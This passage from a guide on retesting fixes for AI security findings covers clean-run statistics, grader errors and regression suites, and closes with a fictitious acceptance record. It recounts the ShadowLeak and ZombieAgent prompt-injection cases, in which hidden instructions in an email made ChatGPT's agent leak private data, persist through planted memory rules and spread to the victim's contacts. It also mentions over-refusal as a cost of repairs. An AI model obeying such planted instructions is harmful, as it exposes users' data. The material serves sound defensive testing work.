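The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which models repeated jailbreak attempts, makes these assumptions separately for each harmful question, giving each its own success rate. The bound is therefore clearest for one wording of one question. If testers divide 300 clean runs equally among five wordings, the average rate is still below 1%, but the 60 runs for each wording show only that its rate is below 4.9%.

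The grader must also catch every successful attack. If it misses one in five, 299 clean verdicts show only that the success rate is below about 1.25%. A grader that counts failed attacks as successes can make a good fix look bad. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the grader looked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% when a language model judged the answers, and to about 42% in an informal manual review.

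Testers learn nothing about other attacks by repeating the same one, because each run uses the same input and an attacker can choose a new one. A filter that blocks only the exact wording of F2's jailbreak would pass all 299 runs, and more runs wouldn't change that. The informed tester's work covers this risk better, but it doesn't produce a percentage, because deliberately chosen attacks aren't a random sample of what an attacker might try.

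### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In one public example, data theft through ChatGPT continued after a fix. The security company Radware (2025) found a flaw, which it called ShadowLeak, that let a single email make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak a user's private data without the user opening the message or clicking anything.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
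| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI tells Radware that it has fixed the flaw |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI patches a second flaw, ZombieAgent |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware announces ZombieAgent |

The December date comes from TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Like ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT send private data to an outsider. Radware (2026) says its researchers used what they learned from ShadowLeak to find the new flaw in the guardrails against prompt injection. ZombieAgent could also plant rules in the agent's long-term memory, so that it kept stealing data whenever the victim used the agent, and could spread to the victim's contacts. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also describes it as a bypass of ChatGPT's protections.

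The third check, an attack by someone who knows the fix, is the most likely to have caught this, since Radware did essentially that. The fourth might have caught it too, because testers who assumed that an email could fool the model would have asked which routes for data were still open. Radware's announcements don't describe OpenAI's own retest, so OpenAI may have run both checks and still missed the route. Radware also sells security products, so it has an interest in making the flaws sound serious.

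#### Assuming that the model has been fooled

Opening a link can leak data, so OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. The agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is already in a separate index of the public web, built without access to users' conversations. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one.

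OpenAI promises only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself, not that the page is honest or free of harmful instructions. Testers can check a narrow promise like this much more easily than a general claim that the agent resists injection. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same safeguard as protection when an attacker has already convinced the agent.

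Testers can check such a control without fooling the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending forbidden requests directly to the software that checks tool calls. Ma and colleagues also used prepared malicious outputs instead of a live model, to test whether the surrounding code was safe. For F1, testers can call the sending tool directly to mail the decoy message to a stranger. If the tool sends it, the fix fails, even if no planted email has yet caused the model to make that call.

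### Ordinary tasks and older findings

A fix can stop an attack but break part of the product. In Ma and colleagues' study, between 11% and 25% of failed repairs blocked the attacks but damaged normal functions. One agent blocked certain words to stop dangerous database commands, and its patch also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach".

For F1, testers should compare how many ordinary replies, summaries and calendar tasks the assistant completes before and after the fix. They should also count approval requests, because too many would cause the approval fatigue that the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to look for.

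For F2, the clean-run arithmetic also applies to wrongful refusals. If the assistant answers 299 varied and realistic questions about malware from security staff without refusing any, the refusal rate for such questions is probably below 1%.

Whenever the system changes, the team reruns a *regression suite*, a set of test cases from past findings, to check that the same problems haven't returned. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set that covers core tasks and past failures. Because the wording of replies will vary, testers compare the results with earlier ones by looking for weaker refusals or more leaked data.

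*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that every new version must pass the full suite before release. This rule works for ordinary code but can fail for language models. Suppose a suite has 200 test cases, each with an accepted attack success rate of 1%. If the team runs each case once, there is an 87% chance that at least one attack will succeed, even if none of the success rates have risen. The team would then have to block most releases or rerun the suite until it passed.

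It is better to use two rules. If code enforces the control, as it does for F1's mail-sending rule, a single failure should stop the release. If the defence only makes an attack less likely to succeed, as with F2, the team should set a maximum success rate for the attack and run it enough times to measure that rate.

### Checking that someone would notice

Users may not notice if a fix fails. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply concealed what had happened, and participants still succeeded thousands of times. ZombieAgent was also hard for companies to detect, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the customer's own firewalls and logs recorded nothing.

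The company that runs the assistant therefore has to do the monitoring, and the retest should cover that monitoring too. Testers can trigger a blocked leak without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long someone takes to respond. They should also check that the assistant can't delete or change its own logs, a check the OWASP AI Exchange lists among its tests for agents.

Logs should record blocked attempts as well as successful leaks. A sudden rise in blocked messages could mean that someone is looking for a way around the fix, and the team may have time to respond before that person finds one.

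### Who signs, and what they accept

The lead tester should sign to confirm that the evidence is complete, and someone responsible for the product should sign to accept the remaining risk. Neither should have built the fix. OWASP recommends a formal approval step before a high-risk agent goes into production, and a governance board that includes security, legal, privacy and product leaders. A small company may not need a board, but it needs someone with the authority to refuse a release.

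Sometimes a fix works only in part. If F1's fix stops leaks through emails but not through calendar invitations, the company can still release the fix because it closes one route, but F1 should stay open. If the team moves the calendar problem to a new finding, that finding should keep F1's start date. Otherwise, engineers could reset a missed deadline by splitting a finding.

A fix shouldn't lower a finding's severity until it has passed its retest, since OWASP's scoring system gives full credit only for validated defences.

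Some risk will usually remain after a fix. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. In *ARES* (2026), researchers attacked a model, repaired it and attacked it again, and the rate at which they found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They argue that removing the rest would typically make a model refuse too many legitimate requests. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous. However, the same researchers made the repair and ran the second attack, so an outsider might have found more vulnerabilities.

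Unlike granting a deadline exception, accepting a residual risk closes the finding, so whoever accepts it should know what could still happen, how likely it is, and how much harm it would do. A 1% success rate for F2 is acceptable only if the replies are fairly harmless, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because testers rarely saw them.

### When to reopen a finding

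A retest is evidence about one version at one time. OWASP's scoring guide lists three reasons to assess an agent again:

- **Changes to the system:** new agents, tools, models, memory stores or outside integrations, or a new way of coordinating them.
- **Changes in the threat:** new attack patterns or techniques, or new regulatory guidance.
- **Scheduled reviews:** for example, every quarter or every year.

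OWASP also warns that changes can combine to create a risk that nobody would see by examining each one alone. The mail assistant, for example, forgets everything at the end of a session, so testers had no reason to check whether a planted email could affect later sessions. If engineers add long-term memory, the assistant could become vulnerable to the kind of persistent attack that Radware demonstrated, and the evidence for F1's fix wouldn't cover that attack.

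Smaller changes can also justify a retest. The framework for regulated software reruns its suite after changes to prompt templates, to how the system ranks documents, or to a large part of the document collection.

A company that rents its model may not know when something has changed. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service, although randomness could also explain a single failure. Scheduled reruns would help the company notice such failures, whatever the cause.

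After most of these events, the team should rerun the relevant tests. It needs to reopen the finding only if an attack succeeds, or succeeds more often than the accepted rate. The reopened finding should keep its number and history so the next engineer can see which fixes have failed.

### The acceptance record for F1

This record closes the fictitious F1 after its second fix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
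| Finding | F1, Critical: a planted email makes the assistant leak another message |
| Fix | Summaries run without tools or access to other mail; the sending tool checks who may read the content |
| Version tested | Application 3.10 and the production model, with mail sending on |
| Original attack | 400 runs of LIB-014's four test cases; no leak; positive control passed every time |
| Variants | 60 that worked on the old version; no leak |
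| Informed testers | Two people who didn't build the fix, with its full design; 20 hours each; no leak |
| Model assumed fooled | 500 forbidden orders sent directly to the mail tool; it blocked them all or held them for approval |
| Ordinary tasks | 291 of 300 completed before the fix and 288 after; 4% of messages needed approval |
| Older findings | Full regression suite run; no case above its accepted rate |
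| Monitoring | Staff responded to an unannounced test in 6 minutes; the assistant couldn't alter the log |
| Not tested | Shared mailboxes; mail sending stays off for them |
| Remaining risk | A stranger can still make a summary misleading (now F4); a user may approve a harmful message without reading it |
| Result | No leak observed in these tests |
| Evidence confirmed by | Red-team lead, 12 January 2027 |
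| Remaining risk accepted by | Head of the mail assistant product, 12 January 2027 |
| Rerun the tests if | The model, tools, memory, integrations or sending rule change, or someone reports a similar attack |
| Next scheduled review | 12 April 2027 |
| Status | Closed; mail sending restored; new test cases added to LIB-014 |
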